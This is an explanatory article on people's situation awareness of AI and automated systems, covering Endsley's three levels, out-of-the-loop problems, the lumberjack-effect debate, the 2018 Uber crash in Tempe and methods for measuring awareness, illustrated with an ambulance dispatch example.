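# Human situation awareness of AI systems, and the situation models that people and AI systems share

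## What is situation awareness, and what does it mean to have it of an AI system?

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is going on, what it means and what will probably happen next. The idea comes from flying. Military aircrews valued it as far back as the First World War, and the term spread in the 1980s and 1990s through human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. *An Introduction to the Concept of Situational Awareness* (Pew, 1994) linked this growing interest to automation, which many suspected of reducing crews' awareness. Researchers have since applied the idea to air traffic control, nuclear power plants, anaesthesia and military command. They now also apply it to people who work with or oversee AI systems, where the AI system is one of the things a person has to keep track of.

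The usual definition of situation awareness, from Mica Endsley in 1988, has three levels. Level 1 is "the perception of the elements in the environment" within a certain region and period. Level 2 is "the comprehension of their meaning", and level 3 is "the projection of their status in the near future". The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research agenda that applies the idea to AI, uses the same three levels.

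In a city ambulance control room, for example, an AI system might take in the call-takers' notes, estimate how urgent each case is and how long each free vehicle would need to reach it, and assign a vehicle, while one operator supervises. She has level 1 awareness if she has noticed that three calls are open in the north of the city and that one vehicle is free there. She has level 2 if she understands that the next assignment will leave the north without cover. She has level 3 if she expects that a patient who has a cardiac arrest there in the next half hour would wait too long, and she may then move a vehicle before anyone calls.

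A person can perceive much of a situation correctly and still misunderstand it. Pew's example is a Northwest Airlines crew at Detroit who took off without setting the flaps. Air traffic control had interrupted their checklist before they checked the flaps, and they had just received a windshear alert. When the aircraft behaved badly on take-off, they mistook the symptoms for windshear, responded accordingly, and crashed, although the aircraft could have become airborne with proper handling.

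Errors of this kind involve two sorts of knowledge that are easy to confuse. A mental model is a person's fairly stable understanding of how a system works and what it can do. A situation model is a person's current picture of one situation, and it goes out of date within minutes unless the person keeps updating it. The ambulance operator's mental model might include the fact that the AI system underestimates journey times over the river bridge at rush hour. Her situation model includes the fact that it is now rush hour and that the system has just sent a vehicle over the bridge. She needs both to see the problem. If her mental model is wrong, she can watch every number on the screen and still draw the wrong conclusion.

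### Awareness measured against what?

The concept has had critics from the start. Stanton and colleagues noted in *State-of-Science* that it has no universally accepted definition, and one rival school attributes awareness to the whole system of people and devices rather than to individuals. Endsley argued in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015) that the criticisms of her model rest on misunderstandings. A more practical complaint is that "awareness" may be only another word for good performance. Pew reported this view from a colleague, who compared the concept to the emperor's new clothes. Pew took a middle position, that there may be general skills of staying aware, but nobody can define awareness without first specifying what a particular situation requires.

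The best-known evidence that the concept is useful is Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis, which, according to the National Academies, found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. Critics have objected that she included only positive and statistically significant correlations. If so, the 47 studies show that awareness often predicts performance, but they don't show much about how often it fails to.

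Pew's middle position distinguishes the ideal awareness for a situation, which experts work out at leisure or even after the event, from the obtainable ideal, the part of it that a person could have acquired given well-designed sources of information and ordinary human limits. He thought it unfair to judge a crew against more than the obtainable ideal. Experimenters then have to measure the crew's actual awareness, for instance with a freeze probe, in which they pause the task, blank the displays and ask factual questions. Likewise, no one can say whether a person is aware of an AI system until someone has listed what that person needs to know about it.

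### The task, the agent and the teamwork

An early definition of a situation included the machine. Pew defined it as a set of "environmental conditions and system states" with which a person is interacting. For the ambulance operator, it helps to divide that set into the task, the agent and the teamwork.

The task is what she would have to keep track of even without an AI system: which calls are open and how urgent they are, where the vehicles are, which roads are closed, and which hospitals have queues.

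Agent awareness is an operator's situation awareness of the AI system itself. She needs to know which inputs the system is using (for instance, whether vehicle 7's position is live or six minutes old), how confident it is that a call is urgent, whether it handles this kind of call badly, and which vehicle it will assign next.

The teamwork is who is responsible for what at the moment. For example, the system might reassign vehicles by itself at night but wait for her approval by day, or it might hand over any call in which the caller has gone silent. She has to know which rules apply now and whether a handover has just happened.

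An operator can be good at one of these and bad at another. She may know what is happening across the city but not that the system lost its traffic data ten minutes ago. Or she may keep close track of both the city and the system but believe that the system is following up with a crew that has not answered, when that job is hers, so nobody handles the call.

When several people and systems work together, team situation awareness is the degree to which every team member has the awareness that their own responsibilities require. Shared situation awareness is the degree to which team members have the same awareness of the matters their tasks have in common. The crew needs the code for the patient's front door and the operator doesn't, so if only the operator has it, team situation awareness has failed. Both need to know which hospital the crew is driving to, so shared situation awareness requires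 them to agree on it.

The operator is in the loop when the system proposes an assignment and waits for her approval. She is on the loop when it assigns vehicles without waiting but she can stop or change it. According to the National Academies, a person on the loop is not expected to catch an error before it happens, only to switch the automation off or change its behaviour afterwards. "Out of the loop" describes the state of the person, whatever the formal arrangement. Someone out of the loop no longer follows the process well enough to notice its errors or take over, and is slower to detect and understand a problem. An operator who approves two hundred proposals a shift without reading them is out of the loop, even though the system waits for her approval.

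### What a learned component changes

All of this would hold for a dispatch program written entirely by hand. Machine learning makes agent awareness harder to get, in several ways.

One is that a deep neural network has no list of rules to read. If a program always sends the nearest free vehicle, the operator can quickly learn the rule and predict the next assignment. Even MYCIN, a fairly elaborate early expert system, could explain a conclusion by listing the chain of rules that led to it. The National Academies describe a neural network's workings as hard for people to understand and for machines to inspect, and compare the difficulty to explaining how to ride a bicycle. Specialists can probe a trained model afterwards, but the National Academies say this "is in no way equivalent to real-time understanding" by someone who has to decide under time pressure. In Pew's terms, the obtainable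 ideal shrinks, so experts may conclude a week later that the operator should have known the system was ignoring a phrase in the call notes, even though she had no way to find that out in the control room.

An AI system's behaviour can also change over time, because it learns during use or because its developer installs a new version. Even if the system stays the same, its estimates can become poor when conditions change, such as when a hospital closes or a heatwave brings calls unlike those in the training data. The National Academies call this concept drift. A system that does not learn during use changes only when it is updated, but it is still subject to concept drift. In either case, the mental model that the operator built up over months can become wrong without any sign on the screen. The National Academies committee therefore expected it to become increasingly difficult to train people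 to hold accurate mental models of AI systems, and wanted the systems to show more of what they are doing while they run to compensate. It also recorded a dissenting view that people in demanding military settings will be too overloaded to examine an AI system while it works, so they need to gain that understanding beforehand in training and briefings, or afterwards in debriefings.

Learned systems can also be unevenly competent. If a colleague handles a hard call well, it is reasonable to trust her with an easy one, but that inference is unsafe with a learned system, which may rank chest pains superbly and misjudge a caller who describes a stroke as feeling drunk. The National Academies call the underlying weakness brittleness: a system does well on what its programming or training data cover, but may over-generalise and do badly on a new class of situation. They also judged that AI would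 remain inadequate in most novel situations "for the foreseeable future", a forecast that deserves less weight now because AI systems have advanced so far since 2021. However wide the range of calls a system handles well, the operator still has to judge whether the current call falls within it, and the limit is usually not marked.

### The National Academies' list and its open questions

The Air Force Research Laboratory asked for the 2022 report, and a committee of 11 wrote it on a nine-month fast track that began in May 2021. The report covers military command across air, land, sea, space and cyberspace, though the National Academies held that many of the research needs apply outside the military. Much of the evidence came from about forty years of research on people and ordinary automation, which the committee extended to AI by argument. According to the National Academies, a human-AI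 team will outperform either party alone only if the people can understand and predict the AI system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its input and control it in time. The first of these conditions is situation awareness, which is arguably a precondition for the rest.

Calling the system a team member was controversial. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman had argued that the word "teammate" misleads users about what machines can do, and preferred terms such as "supertools" that make clear the human is in charge. The National Academies answered that interdependent work defines a team, that soldiers have long worked with animals, that teammates need not have equal authority, and that authority should stay with the human. The choice of word affects what one studies. Only the operator needs awareness if the dispatch system is a tool, but calling it a teammate also raises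 the question of what it should represent about her.

To work out what people need to know about an AI system, the committee sorted the items from seven earlier lists by level of awareness. The table summarizes the result and adds the ambulance case.

| | What people need to know about the AI system | In the ambulance control room |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: status | Current state and mode, goals, plan, progress, performance and errors, the data it is using, constraints in the environment | Is it assigning or only proposing? Does it have live vehicle positions? |
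| Level 2: understanding | Reasons for its behaviour, trade-offs, capabilities and limits, how it might err, confidence in its assessments | Why vehicle 7 and not vehicle 4? Is this a kind of call it often misjudges? |
| Level 3: prediction | Planned actions, their expected consequences, ability to handle what is coming, uncertainty of its projections | What will it do with the next urgent call? Will it cope with the stadium emptying at ten? |
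| Track record | Past performance and reliability | How often were its urgency ratings wrong last month? |
| Team | Each member's goals, tasks and responsibilities, relative capabilities, the operator's own workload and stress, effects of one member's tasks on others | Who reassigns vehicles tonight? Is the operator too busy to take back a call? |

Confidence needs more than one entry because uncertainty can arise at several points. The National Academies separate uncertainty about the data (the caller's address may be wrong), what the data mean (it may not be a stroke), the projection (the vehicle may take longer) and the decision (another vehicle might have served the city better). An operator who sees only a single figure of 80 per cent cannot tell which of these it refers to, and so cannot tell whether to ring the caller back, for example, or send a second vehicle.

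The table is best read as a list of candidate items. The committee compiled it from the literature and did not test it. The National Academies say that studies vary widely in the information they give people, and that more work is needed to learn which items are most useful in real time. An operator with forty open calls could not attend to every row.

The National Academies then set out five gaps in the research. The first is how to improve human awareness of AI systems in different applications, for systems that learn and systems that don't, and for work at different speeds. The second is how much awareness people and AI systems need to share, which probably depends on the task and on whether roles are fixed or can move between them. The committee also wanted to know what people believe they need to share, since those beliefs determine what they look up.

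The other three gaps concern what the AI system should represent. The first is whether a model of its human teammate improves the system's performance, and whether it should adapt to the individual operator, to her role, or to people in general. The second is how she will know that the system has changed its behaviour because it has classed her as overloaded. The third is whether a system can track its own limits well enough to hand over a decision before it goes wrong. The committee called this last ability "AI self-awareness" and added that the phrase implies no form of consciousness. It differs from what AI-safety researchers call situational awareness, which includes a language model recognising that someone is testing it.

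The last gap is the system's own model of the world and its tasks. The National Academies argue that an AI system needs an up-to-date situation model for its own decisions, just as a human commander does, plus a model of the tasks: current goals, plans, progress and who is doing what. The system would have to represent causes to project events, cope with missing data and switch goals when the situation changes. The committee wrote that machine-learning systems at the time generally performed only simple parts of tasks, such as sorting images. That description is now dated because AI agents carry out long sequences of work on their own, and it has become more important that they and their operators understand the task the same way.

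## Why do operators lose track of automated and learned systems?

Operators usually go out of the loop because automation has turned their job into one that people do badly, and rarely because they have decided to stop paying attention. They then have trouble taking over when the automation fails, which human-factors researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Endsley and Esin Kiris, in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), attributed it to a possible loss of skill and to a loss of situation awareness, which they traced to poor vigilance, passive processing and changed feedback. Overload and misplaced trust can also put operators out of the loop.

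### How it happens

People are bad at watching for rare events. Drawing on laboratory studies of vigilance, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An ambulance operator whose dispatch system makes one bad assignment in several hundred has roughly the same task for a whole shift.

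Even an operator who looks at the right display may not have to think about what it shows. To choose a vehicle herself, she has to compare distances, urgency and the cover that each choice leaves behind, and in doing so she learns the state of the city. Approving the system's choice takes much less thought, and people who approve an AI agent's requests one after another can also get used to approving with little thought. Endsley and Kiris tested this with a simulated car-navigation task. Participants made decisions with an expert system at five levels of control: no help, advice, action with the person's consent, action unless the person vetoed it, and full automation. Then the expert system failed and they had to decide alone. After full automation they took longer to decide, and their situation awareness had been lower before the failure.

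Only level 2 awareness had fallen. Participants noticed the facts about as well as people working by hand, but understood less of what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause, and found that intermediate levels of control reduced the loss. An operator in this state can still read out the position of every vehicle, so she and her supervisor may not realise that anything is wrong.

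Automation also changes the feedback a person gets. Someone steering by hand feels the car pull to one side, but an automatic system can correct for the pull and hide it until the system reaches its limit. Displays can also mislead. Endsley lists the Airbus A320 that crashed while approaching Strasbourg in 1992 as a possible case. The crew may have set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. The same small window showed both settings, the first as 33 and the second as 3.3.

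Automation can overload operators as well as bore them, because it allows an organisation to give one person more machines to supervise. For *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who work with robots in jobs such as search and rescue, mine inspection and apple harvesting. Eight said that a person has to know more as the number of robots per person rises. Two described an operator focusing on one robot for too long while another, driving itself, went onto a train track or into a concrete pit.

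*Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) measured how awareness changed with workload while people operated unmanned vehicles on an inspection job for a space station. Awareness fell by about 20% on average as workload rose, but people differed widely. For 30% of participants, awareness did not correlate with workload at all, and for another 50% it correlated with only one of the two workload measures, the person's own rating or performance on a secondary task. A supervisor therefore cannot safely judge whether an operator has lost track by how busy or calm she seems.

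Trust affects awareness because, as the National Academies point out, it affects how people allocate their attention. An operator who has seen the dispatch system choose well five hundred times would waste effort by checking every choice as closely as she did on her first day. She reasonably looks elsewhere, and knows less about the system as a result. The strength of this effect seems to vary. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on partly automated driving as mixed, with some studies recording a marked increase in glances away from the road.

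Distrust can also make operators lose track of the mission. Several people whom Senaratne and colleagues interviewed had watched robots too closely because they doubted them. One called this babysitting, and another said that it made him lose the "big picture of the mission".

### Why better automation can make it worse

Bainbridge's paper is an argument that automation undermines the work it leaves to people. It can be set out roughly as follows:

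1. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate, and leave the operator with the rest.
2. The rest consists largely of monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.
3. Skills fade without practice, and it takes time to build up a picture of what a process is doing. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it.
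4. Operators have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill and knowledge than usual.

Automation deprives operators of the practice and the contact with the process that their remaining work requires. Bainbridge also saw an irony in asking operators to monitor a computer that an organisation installed because it makes better decisions than they do. If the computer weighs more factors than an operator can, or weighs them faster, she can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

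The second premise is the easiest to attack, since designers can choose to leave some decisions with the operator. Regular simulator practice can help with the skills part of the third premise, but it helps less with the other part, because even a well-trained operator needs to know what has been happening for the past ten minutes.

Endsley's "automation conundrum", from *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), is that the more capable and reliable automation is, the less likely its operator is to know what she needs to know when it fails. As automation does more and becomes more reliable, people have less to do and more reason to trust it, so their attention goes elsewhere and their awareness drops. But there are still situations it cannot handle, and a person then has to step in.

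The conundrum would disappear if a system became reliable enough to need no human backup, so its importance depends on how long systems remain good but still need that backup. Even with the conundrum, better automation can reduce accidents overall. If a dispatch system's error rate falls from one in a hundred to one in a thousand, the operator may be more likely to miss each remaining error, but there are far fewer of them.

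### Evidence from laboratories and a control room

Both arguments predict a trade-off in which more automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens performance when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend it with a 2014 meta-analysis by largely the same group. A system has a higher degree of automation (DOA) if it does more of the work at a given stage, or takes over later stages, in a sequence that runs from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out.

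The meta-analysis covered 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The average correlation between degree of automation and performance was 0.51 while the automation worked (16 experiments) and −0.34 when people had to take over after a breakdown (9 experiments). For situation awareness it was −0.29 (11 experiments), but that result is fragile because the average was barely statistically significant and the experiments disagreed. Five pointed to a loss of awareness, four showed no effect and two showed a gain.

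The trade-off was sharpest where the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. Across the six experiments that included this change, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, although only two of them seem to have measured that performance. If this change does make the trade-off sharper, a dispatch system that marks urgent calls and shows nearby vehicles is safer to take over from than one that names the vehicle to send.

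Critics reasonably objected that the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) instead had licensed operating crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator with different degrees of automation. Awareness rose with more automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts had built up over years. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) lists simulator experiments going back to 1997, most of them in the research control room at Halden in Norway.

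They argue more broadly that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so nobody can deduce how a nuclear crew will perform from what students do in a simple task. In a reply to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning argued for developing design principles from studies of complex work.

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the nuclear study. The first is that the automation never failed. It was a computerised system that supported crews through test procedures, and the fault was in a plant valve, which a good support system might well help a crew find. This objection is weaker than it looks, because in real accidents the automation has often worked as designed while something else went wrong. The objection to the awareness measure is more serious. Crews rated the importance of various plant parameters, and a person can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.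 Crews also answered only at the end of each scenario, when they may already have worked out what had happened.

The remaining objections concern the comparison. Only eight crews took part, too few to tell whether there was no effect or the study was too small to detect one. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not test for a trade-off between performance in routine operation and during failures. When Jamieson and Skraaning asked the crews directly about out-of-the-loop problems, the crews' ratings followed the predicted pattern.

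Wickens and colleagues can claim that more automation makes taking over harder on average, at least for novices in laboratory tasks, and that aviation accident reports often point the same way. They accept that it is still unclear how far the effect carries over to complex real work. Jamieson and Skraaning can claim that their licensed crews did not show the effect in performance, and that the laboratory evidence does not settle the matter for expert work. They cannot claim much about awareness, given how they measured it. An ambulance service deciding how much to automate should probably treat the lumberjack effect as a serious risk of unknown size in its own control room.

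### Five gaps between what operators know and what they need to know

Some of the disagreement may come from assuming that more awareness is always better. Senaratne and colleagues interviewed 16 people about how much awareness an operator needs, and all of them said that the need changes during a mission. It rises when the environment is difficult or a robot is in danger, and usually falls when the robot is reliable. But more autonomy does not always reduce it. Two operators whose robots could change their own level of autonomy had to notice each change and judge whether it was sensible, and one described fighting the robot for control.

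The researchers used the interviews to distinguish five ways a person's actual awareness can differ from the awareness required. The table gives an ambulance case for each.

| Gap | What goes wrong | In a robot team | In the ambulance control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | The operator recognises a need for help only after a delay | Two robots met in a narrow tunnel while the operator was busy with another screen | The system cannot choose between two urgent calls, and she notices four minutes later |
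| Lost | She never recognises the need | The robot on the train track | A warning that an address is missing scrolls off the screen, and nobody rings the caller back |
| Inaccurate | She misreads the situation | A worker took a robot that was planning its next move to be broken, and disrupted it | The system is holding a call for a vehicle about to come free. She thinks it has crashed and sends a second vehicle |
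| Incomplete | She has only some of the information she needs | One information channel failed while the others still worked | She sees that the system passed over the nearest vehicle but not that its defibrillator is faulty, so she can't decide whether to overrule it |
| Excessive | She keeps track of more than the job requires | An operator would not delegate to a capable robot and tried to follow everything | She checks every route through a quiet evening and is tired when a motorway pile-up comes in |

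Late awareness was the most common of the five, and eleven interviewees described delayed actions. In one example, an operator noticed a drone's low battery but was slow to bring it back because he assumed that its fail-safes would always cope. He had seen the warning, but his mental model of the drone was wrong. The interviewees were recalling their own experience, and 14 of the 16 worked in robotics research or engineering, so they probably understood their machines better than most operators do. The study shows that these gaps occur, but not how often they would occur in an ambulance service.

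Excessive awareness uses up attention that the operator may later need for something else, although the framework does not treat it as an immediate threat to performance. A designer who adds an indicator to the screen after every accident may therefore be replacing one gap in awareness with another.

### When an update changes the errors

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied what happens when an update makes an operator's mental model wrong. A person who works with an AI system learns where it tends to fail and overrules it there. If an update makes the system more accurate but changes where it fails, the person keeps checking where it used to fail and trusts it where it now fails. In their experiments, such an update could make the person and the system perform worse together, even though the system alone had improved.

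Suppose that the old dispatch system is right about 80 calls in every 100, and that its 20 errors are the 20 calls in which the caller has gone silent. The operator has learned this, so she handles the silent calls herself, getting 18 right, and accepts the system's answer on the rest. Together they get 98 right. The new version is right about 85 calls, but 8 of its 15 errors are among the 80 calls that the old version got right. The operator still works the same way, so together they now get 18 plus 72 right, or 90. The team's accuracy has fallen by eight points even though the system's has risen by five.

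Bansal and colleagues measured this property, which they called compatibility, as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Here it is 72 out of 80, or 0.9. They found on three data sets for high-stakes decisions that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates. Their remedy was to penalise the new version during training for errors that the old one did not make, which usually means giving up some accuracy. A developer who announces only that version 5 is more accurate doesn't tell the operator which of her habits have become dangerous and, if anything, encourages her to check less.

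### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 40 miles per hour, with one operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

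| Time before impact | What the software registered | What the operator could know |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Radar detected Herzberg. The software classed her as a vehicle, not in the car's path | Nothing from the software. A driver watching the road could have begun to look for her |
| 5.2 to 2.5 seconds | Its classification changed repeatedly between vehicle, "other" and bicycle, and it still predicted no collision | Nothing from the software. Herzberg was crossing the road ahead |
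| 1.5 seconds | An unidentified object, partly in the car's lane. The software planned to steer around it | Nothing from the software |
| 1.2 seconds | A bicycle, fully in the car's path, too late to steer around. The software held back emergency action for one second | No alert. She looked up at about this time |
| 0.2 seconds | It began to slow the car | An alarm sounded |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator's steering switched the software off | She had taken the wheel. She braked after the impact |

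Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it stopped using her previous positions to predict where she was going. It had tracked her for more than four seconds without identifying that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. They had added the one-second delay to prevent emergency braking on false alarms and relied on the operator to act during it, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its software was driving.

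The operator could therefore have no useful agent awareness. Nothing in the car indicated that the software was having trouble identifying an object, and when the alarm sounded she had a fifth of a second, less than most people need to react. She could have had awareness of the task by watching the road. The Board found that she had looked at her phone repeatedly during the trip, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity.

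The Board named the driver's failure to monitor the road, because she was distracted by her phone, as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against what it called automation complacency. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, so there was no colleague who might have noticed that the driver was looking down.

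## How is an operator's awareness of an AI system measured?

After the Tempe crash, investigators had to infer what the operator knew from where she had been looking. To measure awareness before an accident, researchers usually put operators in a simulator and question them. The best-supported method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), a freeze probe that Endsley proposed in 1988. The experimenter pauses the simulation without warning, questions the operator, and scores each answer against what was true at that moment.

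*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) reviews 14 earlier reviews, which together cover at least 477 studies. The reviewers counted 38 tools for measuring awareness and found little evidence about how well most of them work. They recommended SAGAT, which had the most evidence of validity, as current best practice, but noted that it is awkward to use.

### From goals to questions

The questions come from a goal-directed task analysis. The researcher lists the operator's goals, breaks them into sub-goals, lists the decisions each sub-goal involves, and writes down what the operator must perceive, understand and expect to make each decision. One of the ambulance operator's goals is to keep every part of the city covered, and one decision this involves is whether to accept the system's next assignment. To decide, she needs to know which vehicles are free (level 1), which area the assignment would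 leave without cover (level 2) and how soon another vehicle will come free there (level 3). She also needs to know whether the system is using current vehicle positions, so the analysis produces questions about the system as well as the city.

Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, describe the next steps in detail. (This is Tristan Endsley, not Mica.) Their 31 participants did four jobs at once in an aircraft simulator: watching dials and lights, answering radio calls, managing fuel, and steering whenever the autopilot failed. The researchers used a task analysis to write 91 yes-or-no questions. Some level 1 questions were about whether a particular pump was on. A level 2 question might be whether the fuel in a tank was rising or falling, which participants could work out only if they knew the state of every pump connected to the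 tank and how the flows combined. A level 3 question might be whether the tank would fall below its limit in the next 30 seconds.

The simulation ran for 24 minutes and stopped twelve times, at random intervals of 1.5 to 2.5 minutes. At each stop, the researchers blanked the display and drew six questions at each level from the bank. Because the timing and questions were random, participants could not prepare by memorising the fuel gauge just before a pause.

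Guessing inflates the scores, since someone who knows nothing will get about half of the yes-or-no questions right. The usual correction is:

corrected score = (proportion right − chance) / (1 − chance)

Participants answered 4.87 of 6 questions correctly on average (81%), which the correction lowers to 62%. Smith and colleagues adjusted for difficulty instead. If a share *p* of all participants answered a question correctly, a right answer added 1 − *p* to the score and a wrong answer subtracted *p*. For example, if 90% of participants correctly answered that a pump was on, a right answer added 0.1 and a wrong answer subtracted 0.9. They also averaged scores over three neighbouring trials, because scores from a single pause are noisy.

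### Nine questions for the ambulance operator

Suppose the ambulance service tests its operator in a simulator and freezes the simulation at 21:47 to ask her questions. Each question has four possible answers, so she has a one in four chance of guessing correctly.

| Subject and level | Question | True answer | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task, 1 | How many calls are open in the north? | Three | Three |
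| Task, 2 | Which area has the least cover? | The north | The north |
| Task, 3 | Which hospital will have the longest queue at 22:00? | City General | City General |
| Agent, 1 | How old is the position the system is using for vehicle 7? | Over five minutes | Over five minutes |
| Agent, 2 | Why did it prefer vehicle 7 to vehicle 4 for the last call? | Vehicle 4's shift is about to end | Vehicle 7 was closer |
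| Agent, 3 | Which vehicle will it send if the next urgent call comes from the stadium? | Vehicle 2 | Vehicle 7 |
| Teamwork, 1 | Which calls is it assigning without approval? | All except silent calls | All except silent calls |
| Teamwork, 2 | Who has to ring back the crew that has not answered? | She does | She does |
| Teamwork, 3 | What will it do if she ignores its current proposal for a minute? | Send the vehicle anyway | Ask her again |

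She answered six of the nine questions correctly, which is 67%, or 56% after correcting for guessing. Her separate corrected scores are more useful than the total, at 100% for task awareness, 56% for teamwork awareness and only 11% for agent awareness. She follows the city well and knows that the system is using an old position, but she doesn't know why it makes its choices or what it will do next.

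Three questions about the system are far too few to rely on, because someone who knew nothing about it would get at least one right 58% of the time by guessing. The service would need many pauses, several operators and a larger bank of questions to draw any conclusions about a typical operator, let alone this one.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean the operator is at fault, either. Charles Billings made this point in a commentary in *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995), using Pew's distinction between actual, obtainable and ideal awareness. If experts regularly know less than they could have known, the display presents the information badly or their training is poor. If they could have known much less than they needed to, the designer has usually left something out. The operator in Tempe would have failed any question about how the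 software had classified Herzberg, because the car did not show her that. Before the ambulance service retrains its operator, it should check whether her screen shows when shifts end.

### Turning the three levels into questions about an AI system

The agent questions in the table follow a scheme called SAFE-AI, which Sanneman and Shah (2022) set out in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*. Researchers in explainable AI develop techniques for making AI systems understandable to people. Sanneman and Shah argued that these researchers should first establish what a particular person needs to know, and then test whether the explanation gave it to her. They divided explanations into three levels:

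- Level 1 covers what the system did or is doing, including its inputs and outputs.
- Level 2 covers why it did so and how this relates to its goals. For a classifier, that might mean which features of the input mattered most. For a planning system, it might mean its constraints and the costs it assigns to different actions.
- Level 3 covers what it will do next, what it would do in a similar case, and what would have to change for it to do something else.

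One example is an imaginary planetary rover that chooses its own route and classifies rocks from camera images. An engineer monitors its health and a scientist monitors its research, so an explanation that helps one of them could be useless to the other. When the experimenter freezes the simulation, they might ask the engineer for the current battery level, how much power the rover needs to reach its next stop, and whether it will have enough left to do the science there. The scientist needs to know how the rover classified a rock, which features led to that classification, and whether it would change in different light.

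Sanneman and Shah also point out that a person who understands the reasons for a system's behaviour cannot always predict it. A skilled engineer might calculate from the rover's power use whether it will reach the next stop, but often she won't have time. An interface that explains a system's behaviour well but doesn't predict it can therefore leave a gap in the operator's level 3 awareness, which only a separate level 3 question would reveal.

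The scheme is a proposal, and it is hard to apply to learned systems because the experimenter also needs to know the right answers. Level 1 answers are in the system's records. For level 3, the experimenter can copy the system, give it the stadium call and see which vehicle it sends. But the reason for a learned system's choice may not be recorded anywhere. If the experimenter takes the answer from an explanation tool, the operator is marked correct for agreeing with the tool, which may be wrong. It is safer to change one input at a time and rerun the system. If it sends vehicle 4 once the end of the shift moves back two hours, the experimenter has good grounds for marking "the shift" as correct.

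### Asking people what they think the system can do

A freeze probe mostly tests a person's situation model. Testing her mental model of the system, including her beliefs about which calls it handles badly, requires different questions, which the experimenter can ask without stopping the task.

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, participants estimated how many questions they and another agent had each got right. Some believed the agent was an AI system, and others believed it was a person. The agent was equally accurate on each topic in both cases, so a difference between the two groups' estimates of its score had to come from what people believed about AI.

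The one third of participants who never learned the true scores expected the AI system to get 3.0 more of the 12 questions right than they had, but expected another person to get only 0.8 more. Those who saw the true scores adjusted their estimates mostly within the first four to six sets, but after all 16 sets they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate people. Participants also expected an AI system's ability to vary less from topic to topic than a person's.

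Kelly and colleagues analysed the estimates with item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to infer each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty from exam results. They used people's estimates in place of real results to infer how able people thought the other agent was and how hard people thought each problem was for it.

The ambulance service could use the basic idea without the statistics by asking the operator how many of 12 chest-pain calls, 12 suspected strokes and 12 silent calls the system would rank correctly. If she says 11, 11 and 4 and the true figures are 11, 6 and 4, the service knows that she trusts the system too much on strokes. It could repeat the questions after every update, when her old beliefs are most likely to be wrong. The participants answered trivia questions online for payment, which is very different from dispatching ambulances,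 and an operator who sees the results of her calls might learn faster than they did. But if people generally expect AI systems to be evenly competent, they will tend to miss the unevenness that makes learned systems hard to supervise.

### Measuring without stopping the work

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Francis Durso and colleagues developed in the 1990s, the task keeps running and the displays stay visible. The operator signals when she is ready for a question, and the experimenter times her answer. The idea is that someone who knows where to find a fact is aware of it in a sense that matters, even if she doesn't remember it. The time she takes to signal that she is ready gives a rough indication of her workload. Real-time probes are similar but simpler. The experimenter asks a few questions during normal work, for example in the form of a query from a colleague.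 With either method, a question may draw the operator's attention to something she had missed.

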